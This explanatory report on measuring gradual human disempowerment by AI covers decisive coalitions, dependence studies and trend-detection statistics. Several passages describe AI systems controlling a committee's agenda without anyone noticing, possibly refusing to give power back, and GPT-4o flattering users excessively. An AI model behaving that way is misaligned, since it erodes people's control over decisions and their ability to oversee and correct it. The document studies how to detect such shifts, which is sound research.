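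AI use can also be low among the people who lose the most influence. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have their job applications screened by an AI system they cannot influence.

These problems affect *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that collects measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and society as indicators of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence is an open research question. Other researchers look for disempowerment in individual conversations with chatbots, though *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats society-wide disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive.

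### A committee with AI members

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, ask more directly which groups have the power to decide. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

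Suppose a five-person committee awards housing grants by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them. The table shows what happens if the committee abolishes two seats because AI now does much of the work, or gives seats to AI systems.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, people only | Of these, AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
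| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people and 3 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a committee of five people awards grants by majority vote. If two seats are abolished, the three remaining people still make every decision. If AI systems fill those two seats instead, the three people can outvote them only by all agreeing, while the AI systems need just one person on their side. Once AI systems hold three seats, people can't decide anything without AI support. The number of grants awarded and applicants' satisfaction may stay the same throughout.

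AI can also gain power without a seat on a committee. Suppose the committee keeps its five human members but lets an AI system choose which 3 of 40 applications they see. The members still form ten minimal coalitions, but none can fund any of the other 37. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes this kind of agenda control as practically invisible, because people don't know about the options AI has excluded.

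Setting the order of votes can be enough to control a committee's decision. Suppose three members rank three projects in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the committee first votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI system that schedules the votes could therefore secure any of the three projects by leaving it out of the first vote.

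In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. Researchers would still have to check who belongs to it, because a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, which is all five members.

RAND gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a change. The AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions might be too costly. The three people on the committee could still vote to remove two AI members, but if there were three AI members, they could not do so unless an outside authority, such as the city council, could overrule the committee. Even then, someone would have to know how to judge an application without AI. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could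 restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise to do so.

The model is easiest to apply where formal rules determine who decides what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no defined centre of authority and no explicit objectives, so nobody could list its decisive coalitions. Even on a committee, a person who always follows a chatbot's advice still counts as a human member. To catch such cases, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks AI handles. The bank example shows why the override rate alone would be hard to interpret.

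### Power among people

AI could also shift influence from most people to a few. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index to track how power is shifting among groups such as technology companies, researchers and civil society. It would cover the bases, means, scope and degree of each group's power. For an AI company, computing power might be a base, and the threat to withdraw access to a model might be a means. Scope would be which of other people's decisions the company can affect, and degree would be how strongly it can affect them.

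So far the index is only a concept. Kim and colleagues have focused on the first of ten steps recommended in a handbook co-published by the OECD. They want to settle the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and get feedback on the group's answers between rounds. They say it is a common mistake to reduce power to money or to a single number. An overall score could also produce a misleading null result. If companies' power over governments rises by 10 points while their power over users falls by 10, an equally weighted average of the two does not change.

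### The sceptics' case

Davidson thinks AI is much more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to disempower everyone. He argues that even if AI does all the work, people will still own the companies and receive the income, and if AI systems earn money, governments can tax it. He guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could leave people better off, and that people have time to respond to a gradual problem.

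Davidson's main point should not reassure most people, who could lose nearly all their influence to a small elite. His argument about time also depends on someone noticing the problem early enough. But he is right that Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures too abstractly to judge how strong they are.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett questions whether a relative loss of power is necessarily bad. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. That comparison is less reassuring if influence passes to AI systems whose goals benefit nobody.

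The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls it "highly speculative" that individual losses of autonomy could add up to broader effects on society, and says researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure such effects. There is also no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI. If an indicator would look the same whether or not people were losing influence, a steady reading isn't evidence for or against a decline.

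The thesis would be untestable if its supporters treated prosperity as a mask for disempowerment and hardship as a symptom of it. But several steps in the argument lead to predictions that could fail:

- Companies that keep people in charge of major decisions should lose ground to competitors that don't. If they hold their market share for many years while AI becomes much more capable, competition is weaker than the argument requires.
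- Governments that come to rely on revenue from AI should respond less to public opinion than they did before, and less than similar governments that still rely on taxing wages.
- A loss of influence in the economy should spread. If workers' share of income falls sharply but laws continue to follow what voters want, the feedback between institutions is weak.
- Decisions should be hard to take back. It would count against the thesis if public objections regularly led governments and companies to remove AI from important decisions at modest cost.

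Today's data can hardly test these predictions, because Americans still do most of their work without AI, and the argument is about a world in which AI could do most of it. Supporters could make the argument easier to test by saying how much reliance on AI they think it would take to reduce human influence. For example, they could predict that governments will become less responsive to voters once AI companies supply a third of tax revenue.

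## What do existing measurements show about dependence on AI?

People are dependent on AI if they would perform or cope worse without it than they did before adopting it. This should be easier to measure than a whole society's loss of influence, because researchers can take AI away and see how people manage. There is good evidence that people use AI more often and for more personal purposes, but much less that they have become dependent on it. One study of experienced doctors found that their unaided work got worse after they began using AI, while a later study found no such change.

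### More use is not the same as dependence

Suppose a translator used to finish 10 pages a day and now finishes 30 with AI. If she could still finish 10 without it, she uses AI heavily but isn't dependent on it, even if she strongly prefers working with it. If she could now manage only 8 pages without it, she has lost skill. If she wants to cut down but keeps opening the chatbot, she has trouble stopping, whether or not she has lost skill.

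A count of the pages she translates with AI would be 30 in every case. To show that AI reduced what she can translate on her own by two pages a day, researchers would need to know how many she finished before she used AI and how many she can finish without it now. They would also need to know how the output of similar translators who didn't use AI changed over the same period, since the texts may have become harder.

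### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. For example, someone might submit an AI-written public comment on a plan to clear a forest even though the comment doesn't express their real view.

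The researchers could rarely see what users truly valued or did next, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

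The researchers also rated reliance, which is closer to dependence. A moderate rating means the user has difficulty functioning without AI, and a severe one means the user can't function without it. The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe. If those were all such conversations in the sample, they made up about 1 in 400.

The 0.076% is the share of conversations rated severe, not the share of people who are dependent. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so someone who consults Claude about every small decision in a hundred short chats might seem only mildly reliant in each. Estimates of rare problems are also sensitive to rating errors. If the models wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors lower the figure, since an initial filter discarded roughly a tenth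 of the moderate and severe cases.

To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the researchers doubt that the releases alone explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

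Better models alone could have produced the rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and the share of potentially disempowering conversations rises from 3% to 4.3% although there are still only 30 of them.

The ratings are better evidence of what users prefer. Users gave conversations with potential for disempowerment a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that conflicted with their values, often because they regretted it. A company that relied on ratings alone would therefore count many risky conversations as successes.

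### Posts about ChatGPT

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied what users choose to tell each other. They collected 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a forum on the website Reddit. They also designed a monitoring method called PuLSE, which works as follows:

1. A language model converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
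2. A neural network called a sparse autoencoder finds 64 recurring features in the posts so far. Nobody has to choose the topics in advance.
3. Another language model reads examples of each feature and labels it, for instance as "therapy".
4. People choose which features to watch, and a statistical test checks whether each one has grown more than 5% above its earlier average.
5. If the features no longer describe new posts well, the network learns a new set. This happened three times in the three years.

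An ordinary test repeated every day would eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing had changed. PuLSE instead keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the watched features below a fixed limit, which Dai and colleagues set at 10%. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and makes a fair bet every day that the topic has grown. If it hasn't, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $10 is at most 1 in 10, so the system can stay within the limit by waiting for $10 before raising the alarm.

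The share of forum posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb around May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. PuLSE, applied retrospectively to these posts, would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024. That was before OpenAI published its trial with MIT on chatbots and wellbeing in March 2025, and before it withdrew an update in April that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

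Dai and colleagues conclude that PuLSE could have detected the trend months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. This is fair if it refers to the growth in emotional use, but, as they note, OpenAI had already named the risk in a section on emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o.

The researchers also chose to test therapy posts after learning that emotional use had become important. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, so someone watching in 2024 would have had to decide which alert mattered. When the therapy test used the features learned in early 2023, it never raised an alert.

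In September 2025, OpenAI reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. This is compatible with the forum data, because the share of posts on a topic reflects what users find worth discussing in public rather than what they message ChatGPT about. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, and Dai and colleagues think this may be because using AI for programming had become routine. If so, people may stop posting about a use of AI just as they come to depend on it.

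The share of ChatGPT messages that are emotional doesn't measure how often people turn to ChatGPT when they are upset. Suppose someone sends ChatGPT 1,000 messages in a month. They are upset 20 times that month and turn to ChatGPT 15 of those times, sending two messages each time. Only 3% of their messages are emotional, but they turn to ChatGPT in 75% of their difficult moments. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the second percentage by counting how often people take their feelings to AI, to other people or to nobody. Even 75% would not prove dependence, because the person may have coped no better before they used ChatGPT.

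When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users' reactions suggested that some were strongly attached to the old model. In the week after the release, people wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these posts, or 30%, involved emotional engagement. That is far above 1.9%, but people who are upset are more likely to post. The complaints show that some users badly missed GPT-4o, but they don't show that those users were worse off than before they started using it.

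### The same people a year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 US adults from June 2024 to August 2025. Participants rated their own dependence on AI by answering five questions. Their average total score rose from 6.01 to 6.87, on a scale from 5 to 20.

The rise is statistically clear, since the reported effect size implies a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 1.27 points. But the rise is small, at less than 6% of the 15-point range, and the average participant still scored close to the minimum. Only 41% of participants reported more dependence than at the start.

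The panel began as a five-week experiment in which some participants used AI daily for social and emotional purposes while the others used it as they normally would. The original researchers found no measurable increase in dependence over the five weeks. Among the 114 people who returned a year later, however, average dependence had risen by 0.32 points by the end of the experiment (interval from about zero to 0.65). The early null result was therefore compatible with most of the rise that Suh and colleagues later found.

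Of the 149 people who completed the experiment, 35 did not answer the later survey. They were younger and more impulsive on average, and 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. Dropout can't easily explain the rise, because the missing people's scores would have had to fall by an average of 2.8 points (0.86 × 114 / 35) to cancel it. They had reported about as much dependence as the others at the end of the experiment, so most were probably too close to the minimum of 5 to fall that far. If more vulnerable people became more dependent than others, the true rise could be larger.

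The lack of a comparison group without AI is a more serious problem. Over those 14 months, AI improved, the news covered it constantly, and people may have become readier to call themselves dependent. Comparing the two groups from the original experiment doesn't help, because both used AI. A year later, the group that had used it daily scored 0.48 points higher than the other. The interval for that difference runs from about −0.4 to +1.4. It includes zero, so this is a null result, but the five weeks of assigned use could still have had an effect larger than the whole average rise.

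The panel helps to separate dependence from preference. Participants' dependence scores rose while their positive attitudes towards AI declined and their motivation to use it hardly changed overall, so growing enthusiasm doesn't explain the higher scores.

In the final survey, Suh and colleagues also asked whether participants had trouble stopping their AI use, with statements about lost sleep, neglected tasks and hiding their use from others. Only 7 of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint of this scale. The researchers asked these questions only once, so they can't tell whether such problems had become more common. People who used AI more often tended to score higher, but frequency accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. Scores were more closely related to using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, though people who already had trouble stopping may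 also have turned to AI for comfort.

### Doctors working without AI

To find out whether people have lost skill, researchers have to test them without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) reports such a test of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

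After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

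Other changes at the centres could still have caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and it lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. A heavier workload may also have left the doctors more rushed or tired, since the study covers 795 examinations before AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI.

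Chance may also have made the fall look larger. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres where it had started higher, which they took as a sign that even very skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre that finds unusually many adenomas in one three-month period, partly by luck, will usually find fewer in the next, with or without AI.

It is also unclear how much the fall would harm patients. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. But the interval for the change runs from −0.03 to +0.03, so the doctors could have been missing almost half of the advanced adenomas they used to find.

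A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The interval excludes a fall of more than about 5 percentage points, so an effect as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely in this group, but a fall of 3 or 4 points remains possible.

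Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and less attentive doctors might miss those first. And the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

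The result for the seven less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. The final rate was not significantly different from the initial one once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. But an average of about 17 months had passed, and trainees would normally improve in that time, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

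### When does lost skill matter?

People can lose a skill without becoming worse off. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In colonoscopy, the net effect on detection depends on how often AI is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, the average detection rate rises as long as doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations, since 6.0 / (8.1 + 6.0) ≈ 0.43.

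However, lost skill could inflate the 8.1 points. When the same doctors work both with and without AI in a trial, any decline that AI use causes in their unaided work makes AI look better. For example, if AI raised detection 2 points above the doctors' original rate while their unaided detection fell by 6, the trial would report a gain of 8. Doctors who always used AI would then find only slightly more adenomas than before, and those who used it less than three-quarters of the time would find fewer.

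### Skills that people never build

Laboratory experiments can include a comparison group without AI, but they usually end too soon to show a lasting loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, about half of whom had AI help at first. Everyone had to solve the last three problems without AI. The group that had started with AI help solved 76% of them, compared with 89% in the other group, and also skipped more problems. The paper reports the same pattern for mathematics.

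This is evidence that using AI can quickly reduce people's unaided performance relative to others who have been working alone. It doesn't show that the AI users had become worse than they were before the experiment. The comparison group had more practice, and some AI users may have given up because they had just lost an easier way of working. The effect was also measured so soon after the help ended that it might have disappeared by the next day.

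In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But the researchers randomised only the price of help, and people who find puzzles difficult are more likely to ask for it, so the help may not have caused the difference. Comparing everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help would avoid this problem, although people who ignored the price would make the difference smaller.

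The distinction between losing a skill and never building it matters most for people who learn with AI from the start, such as new programmers. They have never programmed without AI, so a before-and-after study can't detect their dependence, even if they can't write a simple program alone. Researchers would have to compare them with people who learned to program without AI, and that group is likely to shrink as AI spreads.

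### How much of this is dependence?

The table compares the studies by the two comparisons needed to show that AI has made people perform or cope worse.

| Evidence | What it measures | Compared with the same people before AI? | Compared with people without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations | Signs of reliance in single conversations | No | No |
| Posts about ChatGPT | What users choose to discuss | No | No |
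| Year-long panel | Self-assessed dependence | No, only with mid-2024, when AI was already in wide use | No |
| Polish doctors | Unaided detection while still using AI on other days | Yes | No |
| Norwegian doctors | Unaided detection after AI's removal | Yes | No |
| Reading experiment | Unaided success soon after AI help | Only within the experiment | Yes |
| Logic puzzles | Unaided speed soon after AI help | Only within the experiment | Yes, but people chose whether to use AI |

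The forum posts show growing interest in emotional uses of AI, and the Claude ratings show that many users like conversations that could disempower them. Neither is evidence that people cope worse than before. The panel comes closer because its participants reported more dependence, but nobody tested how they managed without AI. Only the Polish study found that people did worse without AI than before they adopted it, and it covers 19 doctors over a few months. This evidence is enough to take dependence seriously as a risk, but not to say how common it is or whether it is growing.

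Existing measurements aren't reassuring about dependence on AI, because researchers have rarely looked for it. Wang and colleagues examined the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional conversations with AI, drawn at random from 228. None mentioned measuring whether users became better or worse at coping by themselves, and none mentioned following users over time. Given the size of the sample, probably no more than about five of the 228 papers mention either one in their title or abstract.

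## How soon could a slow change be told from noise, and is that soon enough?

Even if researchers measured dependence regularly, a slow rise could take years to stand out from chance variation. The wait matters because people can reverse some changes only for a limited time.

### How long a trend takes to show

Suppose a survey asks 2,000 caseworkers, the officials who decide applications for housing benefit, whether they could do their job without AI. The survey takes place every quarter with a fresh sample, and at first 20% say they couldn't. Chance alone makes each result vary around the true share with a standard deviation of

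√(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. If the true share rises by 1 point a year, it moves only a quarter of a point between rounds, which is far too little to see by comparing one round with the next. Researchers can do better by fitting a straight line through all the results and testing whether its slope differs from zero.

Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, worked out the mathematics for ecologists who count animals. If each survey has noise σ and there are n equally spaced rounds, the standard error of the slope is

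σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

The standard error shrinks quickly as rounds are added, because each one adds data and lengthens the period covered. With 11 rounds, it is 0.9 × √(12/1,320), or about 0.085 points per quarter. The true slope of 0.25 is 2.9 times as large, just over the 2.8 standard errors needed for 80% power. With ten rounds, the ratio would be 2.5. The survey therefore needs 11 rounds, which take two and a half years.

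If the share rises half as fast, the survey needs 17 rounds. Interviewing four times as many people halves the noise and cuts the original 11 rounds to 7. The number of rounds grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the ratio of noise to drift, so doubling that ratio makes the wait about 1.6 times as long.

| Rise per year | Rounds needed with 2,000 people | Years from first round to last | Total rise by then | Rounds needed with 8,000 people |
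|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17 | 4 | 2 points | 11 |
| 1 point | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 points | 7 |
| 2 points | 7 | 1.5 | 3 points | 5 |
| 4 points | 5 | 1 | 4 points | 3 |

These figures are optimistic, because one in five real trends would still go undetected at the stated round, and researchers who had to estimate the noise from the results themselves would need about one more round to detect a rise of 1 point a year. A null result before then rules out little. After five rounds of 2,000 interviews, for example, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 points a year on either side of the estimate, so an estimated trend of zero would leave open a rise of 2 points a year.

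Surveying less often saves money, but the change goes further before anyone detects it. In one of Gerrodette's examples, a sea otter population grows by 5% a year and researchers want a 95% chance of detecting the growth. With annual surveys, this takes seven years, and the population grows by 41% in that time. Surveying every third year requires four surveys instead of eight, but it takes nine years, and the population grows by 55%.

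### Correlated errors and changed questions

The formula also holds only if each round's error is independent of the last, and often it isn't. A widely reported AI failure might make caseworkers play down their reliance on AI for several quarters, and a survey that interviews the same people each time will repeat some of its errors. A run of errors in the same direction can then look like the start of a trend.

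Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated the cost for environmental data such as ozone measurements. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of φ and the total noise stays the same, the wait grows by a factor of about

((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))^(1/3).

At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.44, so the caseworker survey would need about 16 rounds instead of 11. Researchers who ignored the correlation would also find false trends more often. In a long series, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times the one they calculated, and a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 26% of the time.

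A change in the survey question can distort the trend more. Until late 2025, the main US survey of firms asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17% because firms now reported using AI in areas such as marketing and administration. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 17% to 20% in the following months, through May 2026. Adoption therefore appears to have nearly doubled between early autumn and spring, though most of the increase came from the new wording.

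Researchers can allow for a jump of unknown size by estimating it together with the trend, but they lose precision. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump halfway through the series doubles the standard error of the trend and makes the wait about 1.6 times as long. The caseworker survey would then need 17 rounds. Using the old and new measures side by side for a while recovers much of the lost precision, because it shows how large the jump was. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' examples, good outside information about the jump reduced the standard error from 1.8 times its normal size to 1.2 times.

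### Cumulative-sum charts

Researchers who already know the normal level of an indicator can use a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations until together they become too large to attribute to chance. To watch for an increase:

1. Subtract the normal level from the new result and divide by the noise of one survey.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the size of the shift that would matter. For a shift as large as the noise, the allowance is 0.5.
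3. Add the answer to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 4. Otherwise, wait for the next round.

Suppose the normal share of caseworkers who depend on AI is 20%, the noise is 0.9 points, and five rounds give 21.1%, 21.3%, 20.8%, 21.5% and 21.4%. No single result is significantly above 20%, but the running total climbs from 0.7 to 1.7, 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3, so the chart raises an alarm in the fifth round.

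A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The table uses average waiting times for an allowance of 0.5 from *XCHART Statement*, part of a SAS Institute statistical software manual.

| Threshold | Average rounds until a false alarm | The same in years, if quarterly | Average rounds to detect a jump of 0.9 points | Average rounds to detect a jump of 0.45 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
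| 2 | 39 | 10 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 118 | 29 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 84 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 233 | 10.4 | 38 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer. It delays detection by only two rounds for a 0.9-point jump, but by 11 rounds, or nearly three years, for the smaller jump.

The detection times are for sudden jumps. If the share instead rises by 1 point a year, the running total passes 4 in about the seventh round, leaving chance errors aside. The trend test took 11 rounds because it also had to estimate the starting level from the same data.

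But the chart depends on knowing the baseline level accurately. An estimate from a single survey is typically off by about 0.9 points. If it were 0.9 points too low, the chart would raise a false alarm after about eight rounds on average. With 16 earlier surveys, the typical error is a quarter as large, but an error of that size in the same direction would still bring the first false alarm forward from 335 rounds to 77 on average. Researchers can't measure a baseline later, so every year without one delays a reliable warning.

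### Watching many indicators at once

Researchers don't know in advance where a loss of skill or influence would appear, so they have reason to watch many indicators. If they test 40 indicators at the 5% level each quarter and nothing is changing, they will average two false alarms a quarter (40 × 0.05), or eight a year. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 87%.

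Real changes can get lost among false alarms. Suppose 4 of the 40 indicators are truly worsening, but the test for each has only 30% power because the changes are recent. A round of tests then produces, on average, 1.2 real alarms and 1.8 false ones, so 60% of the alarms are false.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each indicator must pass a threshold of 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5% or less. But it also delays detection, because detecting a trend with 80% power now takes 4.1 standard errors instead of 2.8. The caseworker survey would need 14 rounds instead of 11, or another nine months. Raising the threshold on cumulative-sum charts also reduces false alarms but slows detection. With a threshold of 4, forty charts give a false alarm about every two years, and with a threshold of 5, about every six. PuLSE, the system for monitoring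 forum posts, goes further and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

English hospitals provide a real example on a much larger scale. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses cumulative-sum charts to look for unexpectedly high death rates in 122 groups of patients at about 135 hospital trusts. Each chart has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, but there are roughly 16,500 charts, so chance could account for up to 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts over about three years. Many of the rest may have been worth investigating, and an early alert helped start the inquiries that exposed severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

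### Warning signs of tipping points

Waiting for a trend would be a poor strategy if a system could look stable until it suddenly collapsed. In a 2009 review, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described signs that might appear before such a tipping point, when a system shifts to a different state and doesn't easily return.

The best-known sign is slower recovery from shocks. Suppose a computer failure adds 10 days to the time caseworkers take to decide an application. If the office clears half of the remaining delay each week, 1.25 days remain after three weeks. If it has become fragile and clears only a tenth each week, 7.3 days remain. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so each week's delay resembles the last and the swings become larger. If a fraction *a* of each shock remains after a week, the variance of the delay is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). The variance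 is about four times as large when *a* is 0.9 as when *a* is 0.5. Researchers can therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation between successive measurements without causing a shock.

Some real systems have behaved this way. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake, and both variance and correlation rose as the lake approached a new state. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found these signals of limited use in real lake data, even though shallow lakes are the textbook case for the theory. A study of beehives, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), found that slower recovery gave no usable warning of a colony's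 collapse.

The theory applies to systems approaching a threshold, and a gradual change in society may not involve one. If caseworkers' dependence on AI rises smoothly from 20% to 60% with no threshold in between, recovery from shocks need not slow down, so the absence of warning signs would not be reassuring. A large enough shock can also tip a system that showed no sign of fragility. False positives are possible too, for example if shocks become larger or last longer while the system stays just as resilient.

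Detecting the signs also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.7, researchers would need about 250 measurements before the rise and 250 after it. A quarterly survey would take more than 120 years to collect that many. Daily records would take less than a year and a half, but they help only if the system recovers from shocks within days.

### The deadline

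A warning is useful only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to remedy < time to entrenchment.

Suppose caseworkers' dependence on AI rises by 1 point a year, and the survey detects the rise after two and a half years. The government then takes a year to decide what to do, and training new staff to judge applications without AI takes another two, for a total of five and a half years. If the last people able to teach the old method retire after five years, the training would finish too late. Interviewing 8,000 people instead of 2,000 would detect the rise a year sooner, which would be soon enough. But if the survey began two years after the rise did, even the larger sample would detect it too late.

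The hospital system gives some idea of how long the middle steps take when an organisation already has a procedure. Cecil and colleagues report that hospitals typically heard about an alert three months after their death rate crossed the threshold, and that the regulator finished investigating after about nine months. A government facing an unfamiliar problem would probably take longer.

A slower change can leave more time to respond, even if it takes longer to detect. Suppose that entrenchment occurs once 30% of caseworkers depend on AI, up from 20% at the start. If the share rises by 1 point a year, entrenchment takes ten years, and detecting the rise after two and a half years leaves seven and a half years to respond. If it rises by 4 points a year, entrenchment takes two and a half years, and detecting the rise after one year leaves a year and a half. Slow changes are most dangerous when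 the deadline is a fixed date, such as the retirement of experienced staff, or when a small total change is enough to cause entrenchment.

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change how they use it but can't foresee which changes they will need. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car had considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem.

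Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency that has exceptions. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, although industry had relied on them for decades. That case had advantages that a loss of human influence may lack, including damage that could be physically measured and substitutes that manufacturers could develop.

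### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversibility can justify caution even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore once it was developed. Preserving the area keeps both options open, so people can still act on information that arrives later.

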